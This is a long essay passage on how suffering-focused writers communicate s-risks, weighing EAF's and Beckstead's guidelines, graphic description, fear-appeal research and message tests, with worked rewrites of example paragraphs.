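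EAF's silence could also do little about pessimism from other sources. In *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, several contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum considered how bad the future could be and concluded that extinction "may be the lesser evil". Knutsson quotes the abstract of a philosophy professor's seminar that defended a similar view. After a man with extreme pessimist beliefs attacked a Californian fertility clinic in 2025, *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) traced the ideology to a subculture around a few online influencers and noted the attacker's complaints about censorship. EAF's restraint may still have had some effect, since some people might otherwise have first met the idea in EAF's writings, but these cases suggest that careful authors control only a small part of the pessimistic material available.

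Readers may also learn about negative utilitarianism from its critics, who often describe it vividly. In 2013 the philosopher Toby Ord, who later endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, wrote that negative utilitarianism typically ranks a healthcare system higher the fewer people it keeps alive. If suffering-focused authors avoid the subject, readers may find only statements like this.

Ajantaival (2023), in *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, calls Ord's essay misleading and refers readers to a point-by-point reply by Vinding. Ajantaival's essay defends what he calls minimalist views, which define a better outcome purely as one with less of what is bad, and recognise no independent goods that could make up for it. He argues that a person can hold such a view and also accept duties not to kill, or aim to be honest and kind. This combination is not eccentric, since only 21 per cent of philosophers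 in a 2020 survey that he cites favoured consequentialism alone. Even strict consequentialists have reason to follow firm rules against violence, because a society that permitted exceptions would see more conflict and hostility, which make the worst futures more likely.

In a 2022 essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Ajantaival addresses the implication that EAF was most reluctant to discuss. He concedes that, on minimalist views concerned only with experience, no world could be better than an empty one. But a world full of perfectly untroubled lives would be just as good, and many more people share that ideal than the ideal of an empty world. In practice, nobody knows how common life is elsewhere, or whether another civilisation would use the resources of space more cruelly than ours. Ajantaival therefore warns against concluding that human extinction is desirable, and recommends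 treating non-violence as practically absolute.

An author who followed EAF's first recommendation strictly might not have published that essay. Readers would then have lost an unusually thorough argument against the conclusion EAF feared, though some might never have encountered that conclusion at all. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. EAF's advice seems right for a short talk to newcomers, because few of them will have asked the question and the speaker has no time to answer it properly. In moral philosophy the objection is already familiar, so avoiding it there would mostly keep readers from seeing the replies.

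Philosophers have continued to publish on the subject. In a 2025 journal article, Knutsson found moral problems with various measures to prevent extinction, and a reader shared the article on the Effective Altruism Forum for its Existential Choices Debate Week.

EAF had firmer grounds for expecting better access to AI researchers. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, 21 researchers from leading institutes and AI laboratories, including DeepMind and OpenAI, attended its workshop near San Francisco in May 2019 and rated the content 4.3 out of 5. The workshop shows that the two groups could work together, but not how much the guidelines helped, because EAF had also spent several years visiting other groups and asking for feedback, and Beckstead's document was not yet finished.

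### Beckstead's companion guidelines

In two documents, EAF asked its own side to give something up, and Beckstead asked the other side for something in return.

| | Vollmer and colleagues | Beckstead |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | People focused on reducing suffering in the long-term future | Mainly effective altruist organisations that write about longtermism and existential risks |
| What writers should mention | Practical ways to reduce s-risks; strong arguments against their own views; the value of preventing extinction and of a flourishing future | The possibility that humanity survives but has a very flawed future; the assumptions behind their claims; ways to reduce astronomical harms, where appropriate |
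| What writers should play down or avoid | How bad the future could be overall; anything that makes extinction look attractive; vivid suffering that the argument doesn't need | The impression that longtermism is only about extinction, or that a surviving humanity is bound to have a near-ideal future |
| Whom writers might cite | Beckstead, Pummer and Shulman on the value of future lives; Christiano and West on why the future may be good; Bostrom, MacAskill, Greaves and Ord on moral uncertainty | Bostrom and MacAskill on moral uncertainty; Ord on moral trade; Tomasik on being nice to other value systems; Christiano and Yudkowsky on integrity and on ends and means |
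| Endorsers | EAF and FRI, as authors; no list of outside endorsers | 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Open Philanthropy Project, Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman |
| If cooperation conflicts with candour | Side with honesty | Side with promoting the truth |

Beckstead explained the last rule more fully than EAF did. He said writers should not make an idea sound more plausible than they think it is, cite work that doesn't merit it, discuss hypotheses they find too implausible, or support proposals they consider unpromising. A researcher who thinks s-risks are negligible could therefore say almost nothing about them and still follow the guidelines.

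Beckstead also attached conditions to the recommendation that mattered most to EAF, that writers discuss ways of reducing astronomical harms. They should do so only if they are comfortable with it, they think it could plausibly help, the audience might be receptive, and they also follow EAF's guidelines. Someone writing for the general public could easily decide that these conditions ruled out such discussion.

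### The complaint that the exchange was uneven

When EAF published its plans for 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that the two sides were making unequal concessions. People who give happiness and suffering equal weight already have reason to worry about s-risks, so mentioning flawed futures is a small concession for them. Suffering-focused writers, by contrast, were supposed to cite arguments against their own ethics and soften their case against the alternatives. The reader acknowledged that this might win more attention, staff and money for s-risk work, but said that anyone who thought it important to promote suffering-focused ethics itself might consider the arrangement a loss.

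EAF replied that both documents encourage writers to mention moral uncertainty, and to include arguments that matter to the other group while representing their own views honestly. It also argued that balanced writing would make suffering-focused ethics more convincing to effective altruists, though it was less sure how people outside the movement would react. It reported that its recent workshops and requests for comments on drafts had attracted much more engagement than its earlier writing on ethics, and that feedback on the guidelines had been largely positive. However, in its list of the year's mistakes, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that it had not sought this feedback systematically enough, and that some people in its network were dissatisfied with the result.

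The reader had made the objection before seeing Beckstead's text. After EAF made it available, the reader still saw a difference but thought the arrangement might be fair anyway. In a later discussion, however, the same reader called the guidelines biased against pessimistic and suffering-focused views.

The texts partly support each side. Beckstead asks writers to point out the moral assumption that it is highly valuable for many flourishing future generations to exist. This goes beyond mentioning practical worries that everyone shares, and would show an attentive reader that the case for preventing extinction also depends on values. But pointing out an assumption is less demanding than presenting the best arguments against it. Beckstead recommends four texts about s-risks for writers to read themselves, while EAF suggests opposing works for its writers to present to their audience. None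 of Beckstead's four texts is mainly a defence of suffering-focused ethics.

Beckstead's side gives up little in this exchange, but that is not an objection by itself, since moral trade works best when each side gives what it can spare. A sentence about s-risks in a popular introduction by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to a large audience, might reach more people than anything EAF could publish, and would take a minute to write. For someone whose only aim is to reduce s-risks, that could be well worth a few citations of Beckstead's dissertation. The exchange is less attractive to someone who thinks that s-risk work will last only if more people come to share the values behind it.

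The reader suggested that the best solution might be two organisations, one working on s-risks with an emphasis on moral uncertainty and another promoting suffering-focused views. Something close to this happened in 2020, when the Center for Reducing Suffering was founded. EAF had promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020, but its successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, postponed the review by a few months, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*.

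### The checklist applied to one paragraph

Vollmer and colleagues condensed their advice into a checklist. Before starting, a writer should consider whether a piece on practical ways to reduce s-risks would do most of the same good, and whether the new text adds enough to existing work to justify its risks. The writer might also try an adversarial collaboration, writing the piece with someone who disagrees. Before publication, the writer should imagine the least sophisticated reader and ask whether that person could end up more pessimistic than the writer, or in favour of increasing extinction risk. The remaining checks are whether the text presents other views charitably, with references, and whether people with different values have commented on it. Vollmer and Gloor also offered to read drafts.

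Suppose a suffering-focused blogger has written this for an audience of effective altruist donors:

> Most of my friends donate to prevent human extinction. I used to, but I've stopped. We keep billions of animals in misery because it is cheap, and I expect a civilisation spread across many star systems to treat its digital workers no better. There will be happiness too, probably a great deal of it. But no amount of happiness makes up for a life of torture, so I think the future will be bad overall.

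The paragraph is calm and does not recommend harming anyone. It still fails several of the checks. It offers nothing practical to do and does not mention that anyone disagrees. An unsophisticated reader might also miss the concession about happiness and conclude that the blogger expects nothing but misery. Following the guidelines closely, the blogger might rewrite it like this:

> We keep billions of animals in misery because it is cheap, and a future civilisation might treat digital workers no better. We can act on this now, for example by campaigning for laws that protect animals and studying how to recognise suffering in computer programs. I give suffering more weight than many people do. Others, including Nick Beckstead, have argued that a long future would be overwhelmingly valuable, and many effective altruists agree. Preventing extinction is another good way to improve the long-term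 future.

The new version is more useful to a reader who wants to act, and much less likely to leave anyone thinking about extinction as a solution. It also directs the reader to an opposing argument. But the last sentence misstates the blogger's opinion, since the blogger stopped donating to prevent extinction when doing so no longer seemed good. The guidelines' own rule on honesty requires the blogger to remove that sentence.

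Even without that sentence, the rewritten paragraph omits the information that mattered most to the donors. "More weight than many people do" could describe someone with an exchange rate of two to one, who would probably still want to prevent extinction, or someone who thinks no amount of happiness is enough. The paragraph also omits the overall forecast and the fact that the blogger changed where to donate. In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Ajantaival (2025) warns advocates against both overstating and understating how well different aims fit together. The original leaned towards understating this fit, and the rewritten paragraph overstates it.

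The blogger could keep the first three sentences of the new version and replace the rest:

> I don't think any amount of happiness makes up for a life of torture, which is why I no longer donate to prevent extinction. Many people I respect disagree, and Nick Beckstead's dissertation explains why well. I want to spend my money on making the future better, and I don't want to interfere with how they spend theirs. I may be wrong, and a fight between us would make bad futures more likely.

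EAF would probably have accepted this. When the reader of its 2020 plans asked whether people could still openly argue for prioritizing other things over extinction prevention, EAF's short answer was that this seemed fine. It was warier of advocacy for voluntary human extinction, which it thought might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing and context. The repaired paragraph explains the blogger's values and resulting decision to donors, and gives any pessimists among them a reason not to act alone. It will still put off some readers whom the softer version would have kept.

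## Deciding how much suffering to describe

The blogger's repaired paragraph mentions "a life of torture" without describing it in detail. The fourth recommendation of Vollmer and colleagues allows such detail only in context and where it is "integral to the core point". The recommendation applies to both present and possible future suffering, and to vivid descriptions of dystopian futures.

Their two reasons are that a graphic description might provoke rash emotional decisions that do harm, and might distort readers' sense of how likely a particular outcome is. They offer no evidence for either claim, and they concede that such descriptions can be important for showing how bad some experiences are.

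The claim about likelihood has some support from research on other risks. According to *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, people tend to overestimate how often memorable events occur. A detailed story about a galaxy of suffering computer programs could plausibly have a similar effect, even though no one has experienced such an event, because readers can recall the story when they consider whether it could happen.

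### What abstract words leave out

Some of the people most committed to reducing suffering think that too little description also misleads. Brian Tomasik, an early writer on s-risks, argues this in his online essay *The Horror of Suffering*. He distrusts people who judge in the abstract that torture wouldn't be so bad, because for them "torture" is "just a word they throw around". His examples are concrete and mostly ordinary. One is a woman who woke during eye surgery, heard the doctor's instructions and could not move or cry out. Eleven years later she still had panic attacks and could sleep only for short periods. The phrase "accidental awareness during anaesthesia" would convey little of this.

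Tomasik also describes a radio host who had himself waterboarded to prove that it wasn't torture, and came out convinced that it was. This is a good reason to distrust comfortable people's opinions about agony, but a weaker reason to write graphically. The host had presumably heard waterboarding described before he tried it, and the descriptions had not persuaded him. Tomasik says that nobody can fully grasp extreme suffering without experiencing it. If he is right, adding more horrors to a description will soon achieve very little.

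Magnus Vinding, co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, thinks people have a duty to contemplate extreme suffering even when they would rather not. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, he argues for giving priority to preventing suffering so bad that the sufferer believes nothing could outweigh it. He later devoted a chapter of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) to this principle. He argues that readers have to contemplate real cases to assess it fairly, but are biased against doing so because the thought is unpleasant. Wishful thinking leads them to assume that the suffering can't be that bad, and confirmation bias leads them to avoid cases that might change their minds.

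If this bias exists, a writer who always leaves out the details helps readers underrate the problem. Even so, Vinding limits the detail he gives. He warns readers before his examples, stops after a few and puts sources for others in a note. He also acknowledges that thinking deeply about extreme suffering may endanger people's mental health.

His examples show how to apply the guidelines' test of whether a description is integral. In one, he recounts a murder by listing what the killers did to their victim. Another is about Dax Cowart, a young American who suffered severe burns to two thirds of his skin in a gas explosion in 1973. Doctors treated him for ten months although he repeatedly asked to die. He later earned a law degree, married and lived what he considered a happy life, but he still wished that they had let him die.

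Cowart's verdict is direct evidence for Vinding's claim that some suffering seems beyond compensation to the person who endures it. A writer can report that verdict in one sentence, with hardly any detail about burns. The murder adds less to the argument, because readers can't learn from a list of injuries how the victim weighed her suffering against everything else. Vinding concedes that not all of his examples clearly involve such a judgement. He could still defend the list as a way to make readers think about torture if they would otherwise agree that it is terrible without giving it any thought, but one case would be enough for that.

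Jonathan Leighton, who runs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, uses a concrete case for a different purpose. In *Legalising access to psilocybin to end the agony of cluster headaches*, Leighton (2020) describes a condition that affects about 8 million people and may be the most excruciating known to medicine. He argues that existing treatments are inadequate and that psilocybin and related substances help many patients prevent or stop attacks, but most countries' laws make them hard to obtain. The description of severe pain is essential because the severity is the reason for making an exception to drug laws. In a post for the BMJ's blogs, Leighton moves from this case to a general demand that society give all intense suffering the priority it deserves.

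A writer on s-risks can use the same case to show what extreme suffering is like. Patients can describe it themselves, so the writer doesn't have to invent anything. But the case is not evidence that s-risks are likely, and the writer should say so.

### Experiments with graphic footage

Animal advocates have used graphic material for years, and researchers have tested some of it in randomised trials. *Impact of NGOs' undercover videos on citizens' emotions and pro-social behaviors* (Espinosa, Borau and Treich, 2024) reports a trial with a representative sample of 3,310 French adults. Half watched an 88-second extract from undercover footage of a pig farm, which included workers killing piglets. All participants then received one euro, which they could keep or give to animal charities and petitions. Those who hadn't seen the video gave an average of 16.4 cents, and those who had just seen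 it gave 20.2 cents. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase was 1.7 to 5.9 cents.

Espinosa and colleagues also tested whether this generosity depended on the viewers' immediate distress. Some viewers first spent about five minutes answering questions about trains and planes. By then, their negative emotions had fallen to 32 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 66 for viewers who answered the emotion questions straight after the video and 26 for people who hadn't seen it. They still gave 19.1 cents. Most of the increase in donations therefore remained after the emotion faded, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial role for distress.

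This is mildly reassuring about rash decisions, as is an exploratory finding that the video increased donations most for a petition to ban intensive farming and for two relatively moderate charities, one promoting plant-based canteen meals and the other helping farmers improve animal welfare. But the trial measured an average effect on a very small decision, giving away a few cents, and the guidelines were about rare and dangerous decisions. If one viewer in 10,000 would react to such material by planning something violent, there was only about a 15 per cent chance that the trial's roughly 1,600 viewers included any such person.

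The researchers also asked 50 activists from the organisation that had released the footage to predict the results. The activists' median prediction was that the video would raise donations by 28 cents, about seven times the actual increase. People who find a subject overwhelming may easily overestimate how much a graphic description of it will affect strangers, and s-risk advocates have no obvious protection against this error.

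Effects on behaviour outside an experiment look weaker still. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested a 20-minute film that combined graphic footage of factory farms and slaughterhouses with arguments about health and the environment. In a trial with 300 Americans, 68 per cent of those who saw the film said immediately afterwards that they intended to eat less meat and other animal products, compared with 20 per cent of those who saw an unrelated talk. In a separate trial with 649 participants, the researchers waited 12 days and then asked what people had been eating, in a survey that appeared unconnected to the film. The difference was a third of an ounce a week, which was indistinguishable from zero. A third trial added pledges and reminder emails and again found no clear effect, though only 217 of its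 665 participants completed the follow-up.

Haile, Jalil and colleagues (2021), in *Changing Hearts and Plates*, tested animal-welfare pamphlets using records of about 200,000 meals eaten by students at an American college. The pamphlets had no significant overall effect in the long term. In the first semester men ate slightly less poultry and fish and women slightly less beef, but these effects disappeared. Green, Smith and Mathur (2024), in *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, pooled the most rigorous trials and concluded that no persuasive message had been well validated as a way of reducing consumption of meat and animal products. According to Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn't Easy*, they included only randomised trials with at least 25 people in each group and a measure of consumption at least a day later. Jan (2025) evaluated the meta-analysis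 and criticised its treatment of missing data and its exclusion of small studies, among other things, so its general conclusion is less secure than the results of the individual trials.

Graphic material can also make people defensive. The review *Consumers' Attitudes towards Animal Suffering* reports that a 360-degree film of pigs dying in a slaughterhouse increased Belgian participants' empathy and their intention to eat fewer animal products, but also evoked speciesist attitudes, which give animals' interests less weight because of their species. Readers of a harrowing story about digital minds might similarly protect themselves by deciding that programs can't suffer.

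None of these experiments tested a message about s-risks, and there are good reasons to expect different results. The farm footage showed real animals, and most viewers found it credible. An s-risk advocate has no footage and must ask people to care about something that may never happen. On the other hand, changing one's diet is a lasting personal sacrifice, while s-risk organisations mostly ask for money or help with research, so the failure to change diets may be too pessimistic a guide. The French trial also compared a graphic video with no video, and the documentary trials compared a partly graphic film with a talk on another subject, so neither design can show whether a calmer film about farms would have worked just as well, which is what a writer deciding how much to describe would most like to know.

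### One victim or trillions

The number of victims also makes s-risks hard to describe. Althaus and Gloor's example of 10²⁵ unhappy beings is precise, but nobody can picture it, and people may respond less to large numbers than to one individual, which psychologists call compassion fade. A 2014 set of experiments, *Compassion Fade*, defines it as a decrease in both feeling and helping as the number of people in need rises, and found both to be greatest for a single child. The psychologist Paul Slovic attributes this to the mental image people can form when they pay attention to one individual, which produces the feeling that leads them to help.

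The response to photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old refugee who drowned on the way to Greece, fits this explanation. Newspapers around the world printed them in September 2015. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* reports that daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees then rose 55-fold, while the drowning of 700 refugees the following May received much less coverage. The comparison isn't controlled, since editors and readers may have grown used to such news by then. Still, the photographs had this effect because they were concrete, showing one boy on a beach, even though they weren't especially graphic and didn't show how he died.

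Controlled evidence for compassion fade is mixed. In an experiment with only 60 participants, reported in *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors*, people who saw one sea turtle in trouble donated an average of $2.90, and people who saw seven donated $1.86. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) did not find a difference between charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Advocates still have a decent reason to describe one digital worker instead of a trillion, because readers will understand one worker's situation more easily, but they shouldn't count on larger donations.

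Describing one victim in detail also leaves out the case for giving s-risks priority, which depends on how many victims there might be and how likely they are. A single digital worker in agony need not be any worse off than a person with cluster headaches, who exists now and might benefit from a change in the law. A reader moved by the worker's story could sensibly donate to Leighton's organisation instead.

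### A restrained video and a banned post

In 2024 the YouTube channel Rational Animations released *S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction*. In the script, Liu and Writer say very little about what victims would feel. They give a clause or two each to galaxies under warring dictators, factory farming on innumerable planets, and a suffering program that people unknowingly copy onto billions of computers. They say that any example is speculative and that each particular story might sound unlikely.

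Liu and Writer are less careful about likelihood and remedies. Their script gives no probability for any scenario, but reports that researchers consider the total odds significant. To show that small risks can matter, it compares s-risks with the risk of dying in a car accident, which is about 1 in 10,000 a year and which people reduce by wearing seat belts. The comparison is fair up to a point, but people know from accident statistics how large that risk is and how much a seat belt helps, and nobody has such figures for s-risks. The script also describes its scenarios as "all preventable with enough foresight", though nobody knows whether that is true.

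When the script appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked whether human extinction could be desirable to avoid an s-risk. Another said it could be, if an s-risk was likely enough. A third replied that people worried about this should work on reducing s-risks instead, since the gap between the worst futures and an ordinary one is probably far larger than the gap between an ordinary future and one without humans. EAF had feared this kind of exchange, but vivid description probably didn't cause it. The title and opening line both compare s-risks with extinction, and a comparison prompts people to ask which they would choose. Liu and Writer had even said that the alternative to astronomical suffering doesn't have to be extinction. A title such as "How the future could go very wrong" might have done more to prevent the question than any change to the scenarios.

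Trying to remove frightening material after publication can draw more attention to it. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future AI that might punish people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the site, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. The ban became a large part of the story. In 2014 the online magazine Slate covered "Roko's basilisk" under a headline calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Without the ban, few people outside the site would have had much reason to read an old forum post, though the idea itself surely drew some of the attention.

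An organisation that deletes a lurid essay after readers have seen it may make the essay more interesting. Adding a correction, or a plain estimate of how likely the scenario is, would usually be safer. A writer who follows the guidelines' rule on description avoids this problem, because the essay never contains a torture scene for people to look for.

### One scenario in three versions

Suppose a writer wants to describe a future in which companies run large numbers of programs that can suffer, nobody recognises or prevents the suffering, and the programs' owners copy them across many star systems. The writer guesses that the first step has a 30 per cent chance, the second a 20 per cent chance if the first happens, and the third a 10 per cent chance if both happen. The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent. These figures are invented, but each uncertain step added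 to any scenario makes the whole scenario less likely.

A graphic version might read:

> She wakes for the nine-millionth time and tries to scream, but her makers never gave her a voice. She has no hands to raise or eyes to close. A counter resets, and the pain that makes her sort parcels faster begins again at full strength. Billions of copies of her are waking too, around star after star. Nobody hates them, but nobody knows they are there or is coming to help.

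A clinical version might read:

> Deploying sentient software on a large scale without adequate welfare safeguards could cause significant suffering. The estimated probability of large-scale deployment is 30 per cent. If that happens, the estimated probability that safeguards are inadequate is 20 per cent, and if both happen, the estimated probability of interstellar replication is 10 per cent. The probability of all three is therefore 0.6 per cent.

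And a contextualised version:

> Companies may one day run programs that can suffer. One might sort parcels, learn through something like pain and have no way to tell anyone. If nobody noticed, and its owners copied it across many star systems, more beings could be in agony than have ever lived on Earth. I think this particular future is unlikely, with roughly a 1 in 170 chance, because three uncertain things would all have to happen. That figure is a guess, and philosophers disagree about whether programs can suffer at all. But research on recognising suffering in software could make this future even less likely.

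The graphic version makes the suffering easy to imagine, but readers can't work out the odds from it because all three steps have already happened by the first sentence. A reader who tries to estimate them may notice only the most obvious obstacle, the spread to other stars, and settle on 10 per cent, which is nearly 17 times too high. Details such as the parcels and the counter make the story more convincing, although each added detail that has to be true can only lower its probability. The last sentence also rules out any remedy.

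The arithmetic in the clinical version is right, but the stakes are unclear because "negative hedonic outcomes" could mean boredom. A reader who pictures bored software will reasonably ignore a 0.6 per cent chance of it. The estimate also looks firmer than it is, because the writer doesn't say that the figures are guesses. Halving the guess for each step would lower the total to 0.075 per cent, while doubling each would raise it to 4.8 per cent, 64 times the lower figure.

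The contextualised version keeps one concrete detail, a program in pain that can't tell anyone, because this explains how such suffering could continue without anyone wanting it. It also gives the source of the odds and puts them in a form most readers can use. The low figure doesn't make the scenario sound trivial, because many people would want to do something about a 1 in 170 chance of a catastrophe on this scale.

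Someone who repeats this version to a friend will still probably remember the parcel sorter and forget the 1 in 170. An essayist can repeat the estimate where it matters, but a speaker with thirty seconds, or an interviewee whose quotes an editor will cut, can't be sure the caveats will reach the audience. They would do better to leave out the parcel sorter and say that future technology could cause suffering on a far larger scale than factory farming does today.

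## Leaving readers able to act

Someone who takes s-risks seriously may ask what to do about them. An advocate with no answer may leave that person in despair. But an answer that is both encouraging and true is hard to give, because nobody can point to an s-risk that anyone has prevented.

### Why s-risk work is hard to be moved by

Ajantaival addresses this problem in his 2025 essay on the challenges of s-risk reduction, which lists seven contrasts between reducing s-risks and the goals that naturally motivate people. Helping a friend move house, for example, is concrete and emotionally close. The helper controls most of what happens, can do little serious harm, and can measure progress by counting the boxes left in the van. By evening the job is done and the friend has a furnished flat. Reducing s-risks is abstract, emotionally distant and endless. People can only shift probabilities slightly,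 and they may accidentally make things worse. If they succeed, they may have nothing to show for it, and it is hard even to say what they should measure.

Ajantaival offers no data on how much each contrast matters, and he expects that to vary from person to person. Several of the contrasts also apply to other preventive work. Diplomats who avert a nuclear war have no visible result to point to either, but unlike most people working on s-risks, they might have been among the victims, and they know from Hiroshima what they are preventing.

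### Turning dangers into goals

Ajantaival recommends working towards "proxies", intermediate goals that are easier to pursue or measure than s-risk reduction itself. Advocates start with a risk factor, something that makes s-risks more likely, and aim for its opposite. They counter indifference to suffering by widening concern for it, escalating conflict by promoting cooperation, and sadistic or vengeful leaders by building safeguards against them. Ajantaival also recommends building a healthy movement and making AI systems less likely to cause extreme harm.

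He supports this with Tobias Baumann's comparison to health advice. Poor diet and lack of exercise raise the risk of many diseases, so a doctor can recommend better habits without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. Risk factors for s-risks may also make each other worse. Polarisation can help a cruel leader win power, for example, and advanced technology can multiply the harm that leader does. Keeping every factor fairly low may therefore be better than eliminating one of them.

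A researcher who worries about cruel leaders might decide to publish a comparison of how ten countries can remove a dangerous head of government. This hypothetical project shows how much difference a positive goal can make.

| What motivates people | What s-risk reduction is like | The comparison of ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Abstract | Concrete |
| Emotionally salient | Emotionally distant | Fairly salient, since past tyrants had real victims |
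| Completable | Endless | Ends with publication |
| Under direct control | Only indirectly influenceable | The researcher controls the writing but not what governments do with it |
| Safe | High-stakes | Mostly safe, though a ruler might use a removal procedure against an honest rival |
| Constructive | Preventive | Constructive |
| Measurable | Nebulous | Easy to measure as a publication, impossible to measure as a reduction in s-risk |

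The researcher will find this project much easier to start and finish than "reducing s-risks", but it will be no easier to tell whether the work made the worst futures less likely.

According to Rozas, in *Review of the book*, Baumann argues in *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) that preventing s-risks is a sound priority, partly because present actions could make them more or less likely. In an interview about the book, Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, he called what to do about them "the million-dollar question". He tentatively suggested more research and building a community, so that people who want to reduce s-risks in future are better placed to do so. He conceded that such abstract work "might feel a bit unsatisfactory". He also named more concrete options, such as spreading concern for all sentient beings and improving politics, and said that the work needs broader appeal to make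 progress.

The two authors recommend much the same things. In an earlier overview, Baumann (2021) also looked for common ground with other value systems and left out measures likely to provoke a backlash, such as trying to stop technological progress. But he warned that the most effective measures might be quite different from the ones he listed. Advocates can honestly recommend research despite this uncertainty, because it doesn't require anyone to already know what works. But research can go on forever, and Baumann worried about people discussing ideas on the internet "with nothing ever happening in the real world".

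### Do frightening messages paralyse people?

Most research on this question concerns health. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises a widely used theory that people's response to a serious threat depends on whether they think they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to reduce the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, by avoiding the message or playing the danger down.

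Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), tested this and other theories by combining 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. The studies measured the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message and of a comparison group. On average, the frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations towards the recommendation. If one picked a person at random from each group, the one who had received the frightening message would be closer to the recommendation about 58 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

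A frightening message had an effect of 0.43 when it assured people that they could take the recommended action or that the action would work, and 0.21 when it did not. This assurance roughly doubled the effect, but fear had some effect without it. This contradicts the strong version of the theory, according to which a frightening message without a remedy should backfire.

The comparison is mostly between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Results also vary a lot between individual experiments. In one by Wong and Cappella, the frightening message had an effect of 0.81 when people also received strong assurances and no effect when the assurances were weak. In a smaller one by Ordoñana and colleagues, the assurances made almost no difference. University of Waterloo's *5c. Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts the large meta-analysis with one from 2013,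 which covered only six studies and found that threat had a limited effect, and only on people who felt able to act. The two meta-analyses differ on whether fear works alone, but both support telling people what they can do.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that messages recommending a single act, such as a vaccination, had about twice the effect (0.43) of messages recommending a repeated one, such as regular exercise (0.21). This gives some support to Ajantaival's preference for goals that people can complete. Messages that stressed only how severe a danger was, and not how likely it was to affect the reader personally, improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour could not be distinguished from zero. S-risk messages nearly always stress only severity, since most of the victims would be other beings in the distant future.

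Even in health research, evidence about behaviour is scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference between tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal.

Climate change is a closer comparison, because it is also a vast problem that no individual can solve. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a literary passage. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs, their support for climate policies and whether they would share climate information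 on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention. But it appeared to reduce tree planting, and among people who doubted climate change it reduced support for climate policies. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people who had just read about an overwhelming problem may have thought planting a tree was futile. Another possible explanation is that participants ran out of patience, since the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained.

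An advocate who measured success by shares would have concluded that doom messages work. A hopeful intervention, which stressed that collective action can be effective, increased support for climate policies. But on the effortful task, planting trees, no intervention led people to do more than the control group did. After the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions did better than the control, but the one about collective action was not among them.

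### A test of messages about AI

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages might mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They worked for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online, using three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages at random and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

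Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk came last or second last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The method is good at ranking messages because participants can't call everything persuasive. But some message has to come last, even if all 18 would move people to act. The survey had no control group, and nobody actually signed a petition. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and one odd message about an AI therapist considerably lowered the score for mental health.

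Trippenbach and colleagues give several reasons for the result, including that people avoid reminders of death, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for messages about AI. The health research gives it little support, since Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the same theory about messages that mention death, and none held up. A more plausible reason is that people engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. That would be a bigger problem for messages about s-risks, because readers can at least imagine dying in an AI catastrophe. This is an inference, since the survey did not include a message about s-risks.

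S-risk organisations need not talk about jobs. A campaign for a law needs many people to do something small, whereas a research organisation needs a few people to do something very demanding. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* recommends choosing a specific goal, such as persuading people to take up certain careers, then an audience that can act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues think people in AI safety are unusual because warnings of mortal danger did move them to act.

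Suppose 10,000 people see a message about jobs, and another 10,000 see one about s-risks. The first message leads 800 people to sign a petition and one to apply for a research post. The second leads 100 to sign and ten to apply. These numbers are invented, but if they were right, an organisation with a post to fill should use the second message, even though it would do badly in a poll. A survey of 1,063 of the people who saw it would include, on average, about one of the ten applicants.

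### Whether positive goals are specific enough

"Promoting cooperation" could mean negotiating a peace treaty, running a mediation service or studying threats between AI systems. Many people already do the first two for other reasons, so an extra s-risk advocate may add little. The objection is stronger against some of Ajantaival's broader goals, such as countering "harmful societal trends", because almost any decent policy would qualify.

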